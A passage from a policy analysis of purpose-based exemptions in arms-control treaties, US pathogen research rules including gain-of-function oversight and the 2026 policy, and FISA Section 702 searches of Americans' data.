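Tucker thought such research could start an arms race even if everyone's motives were good. Governments find it hard to judge a rival's intentions, so they respond to its capabilities. If one country makes a more dangerous germ to test a vaccine, another may feel it has to study the same germ. Tucker also worried about theft by insiders. He wanted the United States to declare all its biodefense projects, including secret ones, and withhold only details that would help someone build a weapon.

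### The same words in criminal law

Congress made biological weapons a federal crime in 1990. The law exempts germs, toxins and delivery systems intended for protective or other peaceful purposes, whereas the treaty exempts only germs and toxins. Enemark suggests that this difference may have led officials to believe Clear Vision was legitimate. The exemption could protect the people involved from prosecution at home, but a country can't use its own law to excuse breaching a treaty.

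The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 added "bona fide research" to the permitted purposes. The act also made it a lesser crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess a germ, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that no permitted purpose reasonably justifies. For this crime, prosecutors don't have to prove that the person wanted a weapon.

The statute is nearly as vague as the treaty about which purposes count. It works differently because the FBI can search a laboratory and a jury can decide whether the scientist's explanation is reasonable. (Most of the routine supervision of research comes from other rules, including conditions on funding.)

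### Declarations and the failed protocol

Since 1987 treaty members have exchanged yearly declarations about matters such as their high-security laboratories and, since 1991, their biodefense programs. Many countries have not taken part. In the Arms Control Association's *The 2006 Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* (2006), Nicolas Isla and Iris Hunger explained that the United Nations only collected, copied and redistributed the declarations. Nobody translated or analyzed them, although they ran to more than 1,000 pages a year. The United States had held up its declarations as a model, but it left out the three secret projects.

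From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory, added random visits to declared sites, and let one member request an investigation of another. The Ohio laboratory of Battelle, the contractor that tested the CIA's bomblet, would probably have been open to inspection.

The United States withdrew its support for the protocol on July 25, 2001. Clarke said the protocol would have exposed biodefense capabilities and companies' confidential information. She denied that the secret projects influenced the decision, but other administration officials told the Times that keeping such projects secret was a significant reason for it.

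Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, an account hostile to the draft, argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted a definitive list of dangerous germs and a permitted quantity for each, with any facility below the limit presumed innocent. Ward calls these quantities legal "safe harbors" for weapons work. Russia also wanted to bar evidence from defectors, and at first proposed that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorize investigations. Iran, China, India and Pakistan sought a rule requiring exporters to license biological equipment whenever the receiving state promised to use it peacefully.

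Nobody can know whether the talks would have collapsed without the American withdrawal. But Ward's account of the Russian proposals is a useful warning about fixed limits. A cap on quantity does little to restrain a weapons program if inspectors can't look for undeclared stocks. It also works poorly for living germs because they can multiply, so a laboratory that holds very little today may hold much more later.

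### The chemical treaty's limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar purpose test. Members may have toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, which include protection against chemical weapons, if the types and quantities fit the purpose. The treaty then adds the controls that the biological one lacks:

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
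|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on quantity | None | One tonne per country of the most tightly controlled chemicals, for all permitted purposes together |
| Where a country may produce them | No restriction | Mainly at one small, declared facility, with limited exceptions |
| Routine checks | None | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| Suspected cheating | Consultation, then the Security Council | A member can demand an inspection of another at short notice |
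| Police use | No separate allowance | Allowed for "law enforcement including domestic riot control" |

A tonne is plenty for testing masks and detectors, but tiny next to the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that Russia declared when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The one-tonne cap therefore gives inspectors a clear way to distinguish a defensive program from a military stockpile without having to judge the government's intentions.

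The law-enforcement allowance is much less precise. It most obviously covers tear gas, which police may use on crowds but armies may not use as a method of warfare. However, the treaty doesn't define law enforcement or make clear whether police can use stronger chemicals.

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theater. Russian forces pumped in an aerosolized sedative before storming the building, and about 130 hostages died, most of them from the drug. Russia could argue that ending a siege was law enforcement. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights held that using the gas did not in itself violate the right to life, but that the authorities had planned and carried out the rescue inadequately. The court was applying human rights law and did not settle what the chemical weapons treaty allowed.

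In December 2021, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted, over Russia's opposition, to interpret the treaty's law-enforcement allowance more narrowly. They declared that it does not cover spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system. Police can still use tear gas. The vote came 19 years after Russian forces used such a drug to end the Moscow theater siege. The decision interprets the treaty without amending it, so Russia can go on disputing it.

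### Do caps and inspectors explain the difference?

China is the most direct comparison, because it belongs to both treaties and the United States believes it once had both kinds of weapon. In 1997 China declared a small former chemical weapons program. OPCW inspectors had carried out more than 500 inspections there by 2024 and verified that the program was gone, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the State Department says China also had an offensive biological program until at least the late 1980s, and that nobody has verified its dismantling. Both treaties permit protective work in similar words, so inspection is the likelier reason that outsiders know more about the chemical program.

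Russia is the main counterexample. It destroyed its declared chemical stockpile under international inspection. But the State Department has concluded that Russia kept an undeclared program and used chemical weapons against the former spy Sergei Skripal and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Poisoning one person takes far less than a tonne, and routine inspectors visit the sites a country has declared. A challenge inspection might find undeclared sites, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

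*Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026) describes a more recent European finding that a poisoner had used a toxin from dart frogs. Stricker (2026), of the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called for inspections of suspect Russian sites, and for the OPCW's members to suspend Russia's voting rights if it refused them.

The wording also matters more than the claim suggests. OPCW inspectors could have confirmed which drug the Russian forces used in the theater, but only the treaty's members could decide whether the law-enforcement allowance covered it. Inspectors at Battelle would have found a bomblet but would still have had to deal with the dispute over the word "designed". Caps and inspections work best on large, declared stocks. When a government admits an act but says the treaty allowed it, the outcome depends on the treaty's text and who has the authority to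 interpret it.

Inspection would probably help less with biological weapons than it does with chemical ones, since neither the equipment nor a small sample proves much about intent. Arms Control Today reported that in 2005 the State Department accused Russia of continuing an offensive biological program and implied that Russia was using its right to defensive work as cover. An inspector who found a pathogen and a plausible vaccine project might be unable to tell whether the accusation was true. Regular visits would still make it riskier to run a program as large as Biopreparat, which depended on dozens of institutes.

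### Current proposals

In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. Its seven topics, listed in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), include compliance and verification. In February 2026 the Lieber Institute considered the group unlikely to agree on recommendations before the 2027 review conference, especially because of Russian obstruction. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group on December 7, 2026 that the treaty had no permanent body to assess new science and still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

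Kazakhstan proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety in 2020. Bijl and colleagues suggest a method that such an agency could use. Auditors would rate each laboratory from 1 (good) to 4 (alarming) on four indicators:

- technical risk, such as holding dangerous germs without a good reason
- oversight by managers and safety committees
- negligence, such as missing safety plans or staff checks
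- transparency, including whether the laboratory accepts audits and outside review

They would then average the ratings, and a result in the worst tier could justify a formal investigation. Auditors wouldn't have to prove hostile intent, and a poor rating would not amount to accusing a country of making weapons. They would also identify laboratories that are merely careless, which matters because an accidental release can be dangerous too.

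Averaging the ratings is a serious flaw. A laboratory with the best rating on three indicators and the worst on the fourth would average 1.75, close to the second tier, which indicates probably peaceful work but uneven safety practices. A disciplined weapons laboratory could have excellent managers, careful records and well-trained staff, fail only on transparency, and still score better than a poor public hospital. It would be safer to let a single alarming rating, such as one given for refusing to admit auditors, trigger a closer look.

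Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that governments may fear industrial espionage and may disagree about what counts as negligence, and that the treaty has no trained auditors. Members would also have to accept visits to their biodefense laboratories, which the United States refused to do in 2001.

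## Pathogen research rules: exemptions for vaccines, diagnosis and disease monitoring

Two sets of U.S. rules govern research on dangerous germs. The select-agent regulations bind anyone who possesses a listed germ or toxin, including private companies, and government inspectors enforce them by regularly visiting laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs. The second set covers experiments that could make germs more dangerous and applies mainly through research funding. Officials wrote exemptions for medical work into both sets, but by 2026 they had dropped the broadest ones from the funding rules.

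### Select agents

Select agents are germs and toxins that could pose a severe threat to health, such as the Ebola virus and anthrax bacteria. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department jointly regulate them. Laboratories that hold them must register, write safety and security plans, and accept inspections. Possessing a listed agent without registering is generally a crime. Without exemptions, a hospital could break the law by taking a blood sample from a patient with plague.

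| What is exempt | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Specimens sent for diagnosis | The laboratory secures the agent, reports it to the government, and within seven days of identifying it files a form and either destroys the agent or transfers it to a registered laboratory. |
| Samples that test a laboratory's skill at diagnosis | The laboratory reports the agent and destroys or transfers it within 90 days of receiving it. |
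| Approved medicines, vaccines and some other products | Users follow the law under which the product was approved. |
| Experimental medical products | Officials decide case by case whether extra regulation is unnecessary. |
| Weakened strains | Officials must first find that the strain poses no severe threat. The exemption ends if anyone restores its ability to cause disease. |
| Work on a public health emergency | The exemption is temporary. |

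The exemption for diagnosis is well designed because it depends on a deadline for giving up samples, which is easier to check than a motive. A hospital can identify plague without registering, but it can't keep a collection of the bacteria. The exemption for approved products relies on another regulator's review. Botox, for example, contains a listed toxin, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already reviewed it.

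The emergency exemption is much weaker. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the law caps it at 60 days. The COVID-19 emergency lasted more than three years. Officials told GAO that they left the virus off the select-agent list because listing it would have burdened testing and treatment centers with reports and inspections. That decision also left research on the virus outside the select-agent rules.

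The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) later found a partial solution. In November 2021 it listed certain laboratory-made hybrids of the COVID-19 virus that have harmful traits of the 2003 SARS virus, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Clinics don't encounter these hybrids in patients, so listing them didn't burden diagnosis. Similarly, in 2022 the list included an mpox strain that kills about 10% of those infected, but not the milder strain behind that year's outbreak.

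### The 2012 policy and the 2014 pause

The select-agent rules mainly govern who holds a germ and how safely. After two teams, including the Dutch team that had to apply for an export license, showed that altered H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, the government also wanted to know what scientists planned to do with the germs. In March 2012 it told agencies to look among the projects they funded for "dual use research of concern," meaning research that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health or national security. The policy covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins. A companion policy in 2014 made universities identify such research and plan for its risks.

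In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, including a mix-up with live anthrax, the government paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments (those that give a germ new or stronger traits) if they were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or harmful. The pause did not apply to testing natural viruses unless the tests were likely to have that effect. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a study that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

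The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, identified 21 projects affected by the pause. It had released ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, by the time it lifted the pause in December 2017. Virologists had argued that they could not test MERS vaccines properly without better animal models of the disease. Officials released nearly half the projects, which suggests that either the pause was too broad or the waiver was too easy to get, but the numbers alone can't show which.

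Two of the other projects waited much longer. Both passed scientific review in 2013, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page by ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated later reviews. NIH redirected their money to safer work during the pause, referred them for a new review in 2018, and released the funds in 2019.

### What the 2017 framework left out

HHS adopted a framework for the new review as the pause ended. It covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It is enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent (better at causing disease).

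The framework excluded three things from this definition:

- natural pathogens, however great their pandemic potential
- surveillance, including collecting samples and sequencing them (reading their genetic code)
- activities associated with developing and producing vaccines, such as creating strains that grow quickly

The last two exclusions applied even if the work made a pathogen more transmissible or virulent, because HHS didn't count the result as "enhanced".

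The exclusion for surveillance was fairly safe as long as scientists only collected and sequenced samples, which doesn't change the virus. The exclusion for vaccines was riskier. Factories need fast-growing strains to make influenza vaccine, and a special review of each one would achieve little. But "activities associated with developing" a vaccine could also include experiments on a more dangerous virus to test whether a vaccine would still work against it. Unlike a hospital that relies on the select-agent exemption, a laboratory that relied on either exclusion had no deadline to meet and no report to send to the department's reviewers, though other safety rules still applied.

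A vaccine can itself be the risky product. Some researchers have designed "self-disseminating" vaccines, which spread from animal to animal so that each one doesn't need an injection. GAO discusses a 2016 study of such a vaccine against Ebola in African wildlife. The experiments did not make Ebola more likely to spread to humans, but GAO still counted them as gain-of-function research of concern because they increased the infectiousness of a microbe that can infect people. An exclusion for all vaccine development prevents reviewers from considering that risk.

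### Who decided which projects to review

The agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether the framework covered it. At NIH, this was usually the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). A NIAID program officer looked for proposals that the framework might cover, and a committee at the institute decided which to refer to the department's review group. The group considered, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work equally well. The group could not review a project that the agency had not referred, and the agency could reject its advice.

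Agencies had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but HHS never defined that phrase. One expert told GAO it could mean "more likely than not", while others might take it to mean certainty. HHS and CDC officials agreed it was open to interpretation. NIH officials considered it clear enough, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

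The department reviewed only four projects under the framework. It allowed the two from 2013 to go ahead with changes. NIH funded only the less risky part of a third, referred in 2019, and none of a fourth, referred in 2024. Official accounts of the third project differ. GAO wrote that the review group found the project acceptable with extra safeguards, while ASPR says the group found the part involving enhanced pathogens unacceptable as proposed.

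For comparison, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the agents covered by the dual-use policies. Most of them would not have made a pandemic more likely, so nobody should expect hundreds of referrals. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of this research, took the low number of referrals as a sign that NIH referred too few projects (*NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*). That may be true, but NIAID also let applicants avoid the review by changing or removing the risky part of a proposal. If many applicants did, the framework prevented more risky work than the number of referrals suggests.

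HHS did not name the review group's members, partly because staff had received threats, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the group had the right expertise. Wolinetz (2024), testifying to a Senate committee, conceded that American oversight was imperfect but called it arguably the most rigorous in the world. Other countries' systems could well be looser, but that doesn't address the complaint that HHS saw only what its own funding agencies chose to send.

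### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The best-known dispute over classification involved a grant that the department never reviewed. In 2014 NIAID began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Much of the work was surveillance, but the scientists also made hybrids of bat coronaviruses.

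In May 2016, NIAID staff told EcoHealth that the hybrids might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that it was starting from bat viruses not known to infect people. NIAID accepted this in July but required EcoHealth to stop and notify it if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* argues from released emails that the reviewers had doubts about the proposal but relied on assumptions instead of checking further.

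In one later experiment, mice infected with a hybrid virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that the result was unexpected and that EcoHealth had failed to report it promptly. EcoHealth said it had reported the data in 2018.

NIH has maintained that the work never met the 2017 definition, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses infected humans. Critics such as the molecular biologist Richard Ebright say it met both that definition and the terms of the pause. They can cite a 2013 study, which GAO also describes, that isolated a bat coronavirus that could infect human cells. That finding is a serious warning sign, but it doesn't show that a virus would spread uncontrollably among people, which the 2017 definition required.

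Part of the argument over whether NIH had funded "gain-of-function research" in Wuhan was about what the term meant. In May 2024 Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told a House committee that NIH had funded such research in the generic sense of the term, but not the kind that needed special review. People who said NIH had funded it and people who denied it could therefore each claim to be right.

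The exclusions for surveillance and vaccines seem to have mattered less here than NIH's prediction about the hybrids. If NIH was reasonable to expect harmless results, the framework had a gap, because it sent projects to the department based on what officials expected beforehand. The growth limit was a sensible backup, but it relied on the grant holder to report problems. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and barred it from federal funds for five years in January 2025, citing failures to report and to supervise the work in Wuhan.

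None of this settles how COVID-19 began. NIH says the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it. One of eight experts GAO interviewed was convinced that gain-of-function research caused the pandemic. The other seven identified no outbreak that had definitely come from such research, though one of them considered a laboratory accident possible.

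### From the 2023 recommendations to the suspension

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, reviewed the framework at the government's request and recommended ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work (NSABB 2023). It also recommended reviewing any research likely to turn a pathogen into a pandemic threat, even if the pathogen was not yet thought capable of causing a pandemic. The second change would have weakened NIH's argument about EcoHealth, since it would no longer have mattered whether the original bat viruses already posed such a threat, but NIH would still have had to predict what the hybrids would do.

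In May 2024 the White House merged the dual-use policies and the 2017 framework into one policy, to take effect a year later. Category 1 covered dual-use research of concern, and Category 2 covered research likely to produce a pandemic pathogen with enhanced traits. West and Bohn (2025) note in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* a ban on federal funding for research in either category in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

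Universities spent that year preparing for the policy. On May 5, 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days and a suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. That June, NIH explained in its *Implementation Update* (2025) how it would carry out the suspension. The replacement came more than ten months after the deadline.

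### The rules in December 2026

The current policy is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this as work that must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, or helping it resist vaccines. The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

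| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Germs covered | Potential pandemic pathogens | Any harmful biological agent |
| Vaccine development | Excluded | Weighed as a benefit |
| Disease surveillance | Excluded | No exclusion |
| Who first classifies a project | The funding agency | The researcher, who must confirm the decision in writing |
| Outside review | A group within HHS | A single body for the whole government |
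| The most dangerous work | Fundable if the benefits justified the risks | Not fundable |

The policy mentions vaccines and treatments mainly in a footnote, which says that their potential benefit "should be weighed" against the potential harm but doesn't explain how much benefit is enough. The introduction adds that the policy does not prohibit "essential medical products" or countermeasures against bioterrorism and biological weapons. The policy does not define "essential", so the maker of a vaccine against a natural disease can't be sure how much protection this sentence gives.

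Surveillance probably needs an exclusion less than vaccine development does. Sequencing a virus from a sick cow doesn't give the virus new traits, so it should fall outside the definition anyway. Surveillance work is harder to classify when scientists alter a virus to learn which mutations to watch for.

If a project might meet the definition, the researcher and a university committee assess its risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund it, the new review body considers whether the planned changes and safeguards will keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. The body should normally take no more than 90 days. An agency head can ask for a decision within 30 days if the work responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency, or is critical to national security, and its potential benefits exceed its risks. This speeds up the review but doesn't appear to lift the ban.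 Under the 2014 pause, an agency head could exempt an urgent project from the pause.

The new policy also changes the incentives. A funding agency with a promising proposal had some reason to decide that the 2017 framework didn't apply. Now, a researcher who wrongly declares a project safe and the researcher's university can both lose current grants and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body can audit up to a quarter of these declarations each year. The penalties and audits should make researchers more careful, but some will probably drop harmless projects because they aren't sure how officials will interpret the definition.

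The policy doesn't change the select-agent rules or their exemptions. It also doesn't prohibit purely computational work, such as designing a new germ on a computer, unless certain foreign countries, institutions or people are involved. Universities that receive federal life-science money must report risky projects paid for by others. Laboratories that receive no such money are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, a complete ban would require Congress to act.

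The 2025 suspension continues until agencies issue their guidance and the review body is operating. The policy set deadlines of October 18 for the review body, November 17 for guidance to universities and January 16, 2027 for the university committees. NIH is also rewriting its general laboratory safety rules. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH proposed extending the rules to all biological hazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

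### Do broad rules delay vaccines?

Virologists' best evidence of harm is the list of suspended projects. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report, 40 projects suspended since 2025 will stay suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, and some antibody research has stopped too. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so its share of the list is strange if the aim is to prevent pandemics. But resistance to treatment is one of the policy's seven outcomes, and a strain that no drug could cure would be a serious danger even if it spread slowly.

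The report quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, as saying that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, thought it could be either too strict or too lax. His criticism carries more weight because he supports the policy's aim, and if even he can't predict which experiments it will stop, a junior researcher writing a grant proposal is unlikely to be able to.

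Experts also disagree about whether this research helps produce vaccines. Four of the eight experts GAO interviewed said it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One of them said scientists had used it to grow the COVID-19 virus quickly for vaccine tests. The other four disagreed, and one argued that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, not against strains invented in a laboratory. According to a 2023 article that GAO reviewed, earlier gain-of-function work on bird flu and bat coronaviruses had not led directly to any FDA-approved product.

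"Directly" is a demanding standard, since basic research rarely leads straight to a product. But delaying a project doesn't necessarily delay a vaccine. The two influenza projects that waited from 2014 to 2019 lost time, but nobody has shown that a vaccine arrived later as a result.

Supporters of the research argue that it helps surveillance, citing the ferret experiments, which identified mutations that could help H5N1 spread between mammals. Officials monitoring the outbreak in American dairy cattle, which had been linked to 41 human cases by December 2025, can look for such mutations. Skeptics reply that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear in nature. A list of known mutations can still help officials decide which samples to examine first, but that doesn't show that making more strains in the laboratory is worth the risk.

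ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* answers the government's critics by saying that the policy is not intended to impede basic or applied research and will streamline oversight. This claim is hard to accept while the suspension is still in force. Agencies could reassure scientists with a short list of routine work that doesn't need review, such as making standard influenza vaccine strains. The list would be much narrower than the 2017 exclusion, and researchers wouldn't have to guess whether the work on it was exempt.

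The review body must report publicly on its recommendations each year. These reports should eventually show how often it turns projects down, but they won't show how many projects researchers chose not to propose.

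## Foreign-intelligence surveillance: defensive purposes and searches of Americans' data

Criminal investigators in the United States generally need a judge's warrant to tap a phone or read someone's email. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) lets the government use a different, often easier procedure to collect foreign intelligence. This exemption also depends on purpose, but it applies to the government rather than a laboratory or an exporter. Congress has since loosened the purpose test and, in Section 702 of the act, dropped the requirement for a separate court order for each foreign target abroad. The FBI also searches the messages collected under Section 702 for information about Americans, and says it does so partly to find and warn victims of cyberattacks.

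### From "the purpose" to "a significant purpose"

For a criminal wiretap, investigators must show probable cause to believe that someone is committing a crime. Under the original FISA procedure, they must show a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A foreign diplomat can fit that description without breaking any law. The usual justification is that the government wants to learn what foreign powers are doing rather than prosecute the diplomat.

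The act also restrained the government. Presidents had previously claimed the power to order this kind of spying without going to court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Senate's Church Committee found in the 1970s that officials had spied on Americans because of their political views rather than any real threat.

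As enacted in 1978, FISA required a senior official to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence. Courts generally took this to mean the primary purpose, and the Justice Department came to limit contact between intelligence investigators and prosecutors to avoid accusations that it was using FISA to get around the rules for surveillance in criminal cases. Those limits discouraged officials from sharing information before the attacks of September 11, 2001. In October 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act changed "the purpose" to "a significant purpose".

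The surveillance court tried to keep some of the limits on prosecutors, but in November 2002 its appeals court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, overruled it (*In re Sealed Case*). The review court held that the government could use FISA even if it mainly wanted to prosecute a spy or terrorist, as long as it had a realistic option of dealing with the person another way, such as recruiting a spy as a double agent. It could not use FISA if prosecution was its only aim, or to investigate ordinary crimes unrelated to foreign intelligence.

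This made the test much easier to pass. Almost any investigation of a suspected spy has some intelligence value, so officials can nearly always describe intelligence gathering as a significant purpose, whereas they might struggle to show that it outweighed the wish to convict. Congress used the same phrase in a temporary surveillance law in 2007 and again in Section 702 in 2008.

### How Section 702 works

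After September 11, the Bush administration collected some international communications outside FISA altogether. When this became public in 2005, it sought the surveillance court's approval, but by May 2007 the court was insisting on deciding each target itself. The administration complained that this took too many resources and left an "intelligence gap", and Congress responded with the 2007 law and then Section 702. It works in five steps:

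1. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court a certification. It describes the kinds of intelligence they want and sets rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it.
2. The court reviews the rules, but not the individual targets, and can approve them for up to a year.
3. An analyst picks a phone number or email address and records why its user is probably a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have relevant intelligence.
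4. The government orders an American phone, email or cloud company to hand over the communications.
5. Officials can later search what the agencies have stored, including by an American's name or email address.

The court can reject a certification in its yearly review. In February 2025 it rejected a new one for intelligence on the drug trade because the agencies' rules didn't spell out the stricter standard that applies to information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April.

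Dropping individual orders mainly increases the scale of surveillance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025. The parts of FISA that still require probable cause had 606 targets.

Section 702 bars the agencies from targeting Americans or anyone in the United States. But if a target in Karachi exchanges emails with a cousin in Chicago, the agencies collect the cousin's side of the exchange too. This is called incidental collection, and critics have long complained that nobody publishes how much of it occurs. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of targets, each relevant to one of its own full national security investigations.

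### Searching for victims

If the FBI learns that foreign hackers are trying to break into American pipeline companies, it can search the hackers' communications, which intelligence agencies have already collected, for the companies' email addresses and other identifiers. A match might reveal a stolen password or a malicious email to an employee, and the FBI can then warn the company. A company that monitors its own network for intruders still can't see what the hackers write to each other.

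According to ODNI, a search that finds nothing can also help, by showing that someone isn't involved or that investigators should look elsewhere. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board says searches are necessary to determine quickly whether an American is a potential victim of foreign activity or is taking part in it. That is useful, but it also means that a search meant to protect an American can lead investigators to treat that person as a suspect.

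The biggest known example came in 2021. The FBI made roughly 3.4 million searches that year using terms likely to identify Americans. Officials told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that a single threat accounted for more than half of them. ODNI's report for that year, quoted in HotHardware's *US National Intelligence Transparency Report Details Alarming Rise In Warrantless Data Searches*, linked about 1.9 million search terms to potential victims of foreign attempts to compromise critical infrastructure. The Justice Department reviewed these searches and found that they complied with the FBI's rules.

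The 3.4 million total is a count of searches, not of Americans searched for. It includes repeats, so ten identifiers for one person, each run ten times, made 100 searches. The identifiers could also belong to companies. And when the FBI ran many terms together in a "batch", it counted all of them as American even if only one was. Still, if the cyberattack explains 1.9 million searches, about 1.5 million had some other purpose.

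The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, examined victim searches in 2023. Its report said that in most cases these searches "still raise the same privacy risks" as other searches for specific Americans, according to extracts collected by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. An official who searches for a hospital manager's email address to see if hackers have written to her may also find her messages to a friend abroad, if that friend is a surveillance target.

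### The improper searches

A surveillance court opinion from April 2022, released in redacted form a year later, shows how a protective reason can be used to justify a very broad search. An FBI analyst had run a batch search for over 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported that the analyst's reason was that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Justice Department later decided that only eight of the identifiers searched had strong enough ties to foreign influence to meet the search standard.

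The analyst needed a specific factual basis for believing that each search was likely to turn up foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, and had one for about one identifier in 2,400. Foreign governments do try to influence campaigns and might use a donor without the donor's knowledge, but that possibility was not enough to justify each search. The cyberattack searches of 2021 were about a hundred times larger but passed review, presumably because the FBI had better reason to think those particular companies were in danger.

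Other searches had less to do with foreigners. FBI staff looked up people suspected of taking part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, people arrested in racial-justice protests, and crime victims. In at least one of these incidents, nobody opened raw Section 702 messages as a result. The government counted more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which summarizes court cases. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023) quotes the court's description of a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries". The court still approved the FBI's revised procedures.

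### The 2024 amendments

The FBI had begun to change its systems before the opinion came out. Its search tools had included Section 702 data by default, and it now made staff opt in. Congress wrote this and other limits into the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. The act generally requires FBI staff to do the following:

- give a written factual reason, and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer, before searching for an American
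- get a lawyer's approval for any batch search or any search for a religious organization or its prominent members
- get the deputy director's approval to search for politicians, political organizations or journalists
- not search solely for evidence of a crime, unless there is a threat to life or serious injury or a court case requires the material

The Justice Department must also audit every FBI search for an American afterwards.

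The same act widened collection by adding the international drug trade to the definition of foreign intelligence and by expanding the definition of service providers that the government can compel to help. That definition now includes almost any provider with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, except places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), testifying to Congress for the Brennan Center, said it covered "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations. The government told the oversight board that it has applied the new provider definition narrowly, as it promised Congress.

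Searches by the FBI fell sharply:

| Year to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans | How the FBI counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 3.4 million | Every search, including repeats |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Each search term once |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Each search term once |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Each search term once |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Each search term once |

The first drop partly reflects the new counting method and the unusual number of victim searches in 2021, as CyberScoop points out. The later drops are more informative. Searches halved in 2023, before the act existed, so the FBI's own changes had probably already reduced them a good deal. They fell by another 90% in the year the act took effect.

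Compliance also seems to have improved. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports that 98.9% of the searches reviewed followed the rules. If that rate held for all of 2025, about 80 searches broke them. Goitein objects that the FBI has not tracked all its searches, so the true number may be higher. The National Security Agency, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center also search for Americans, and together they approved or used 7,724 terms for this in 2025.

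In that year the FBI used an estimated 786 search terms mainly to protect the person whose data it was looking for, and 3,934 for people who were targets or subjects of its investigations. The figure for victims is far below 1.9 million. This may be because there was no comparable attack, or because staff stopped running searches that would have helped.

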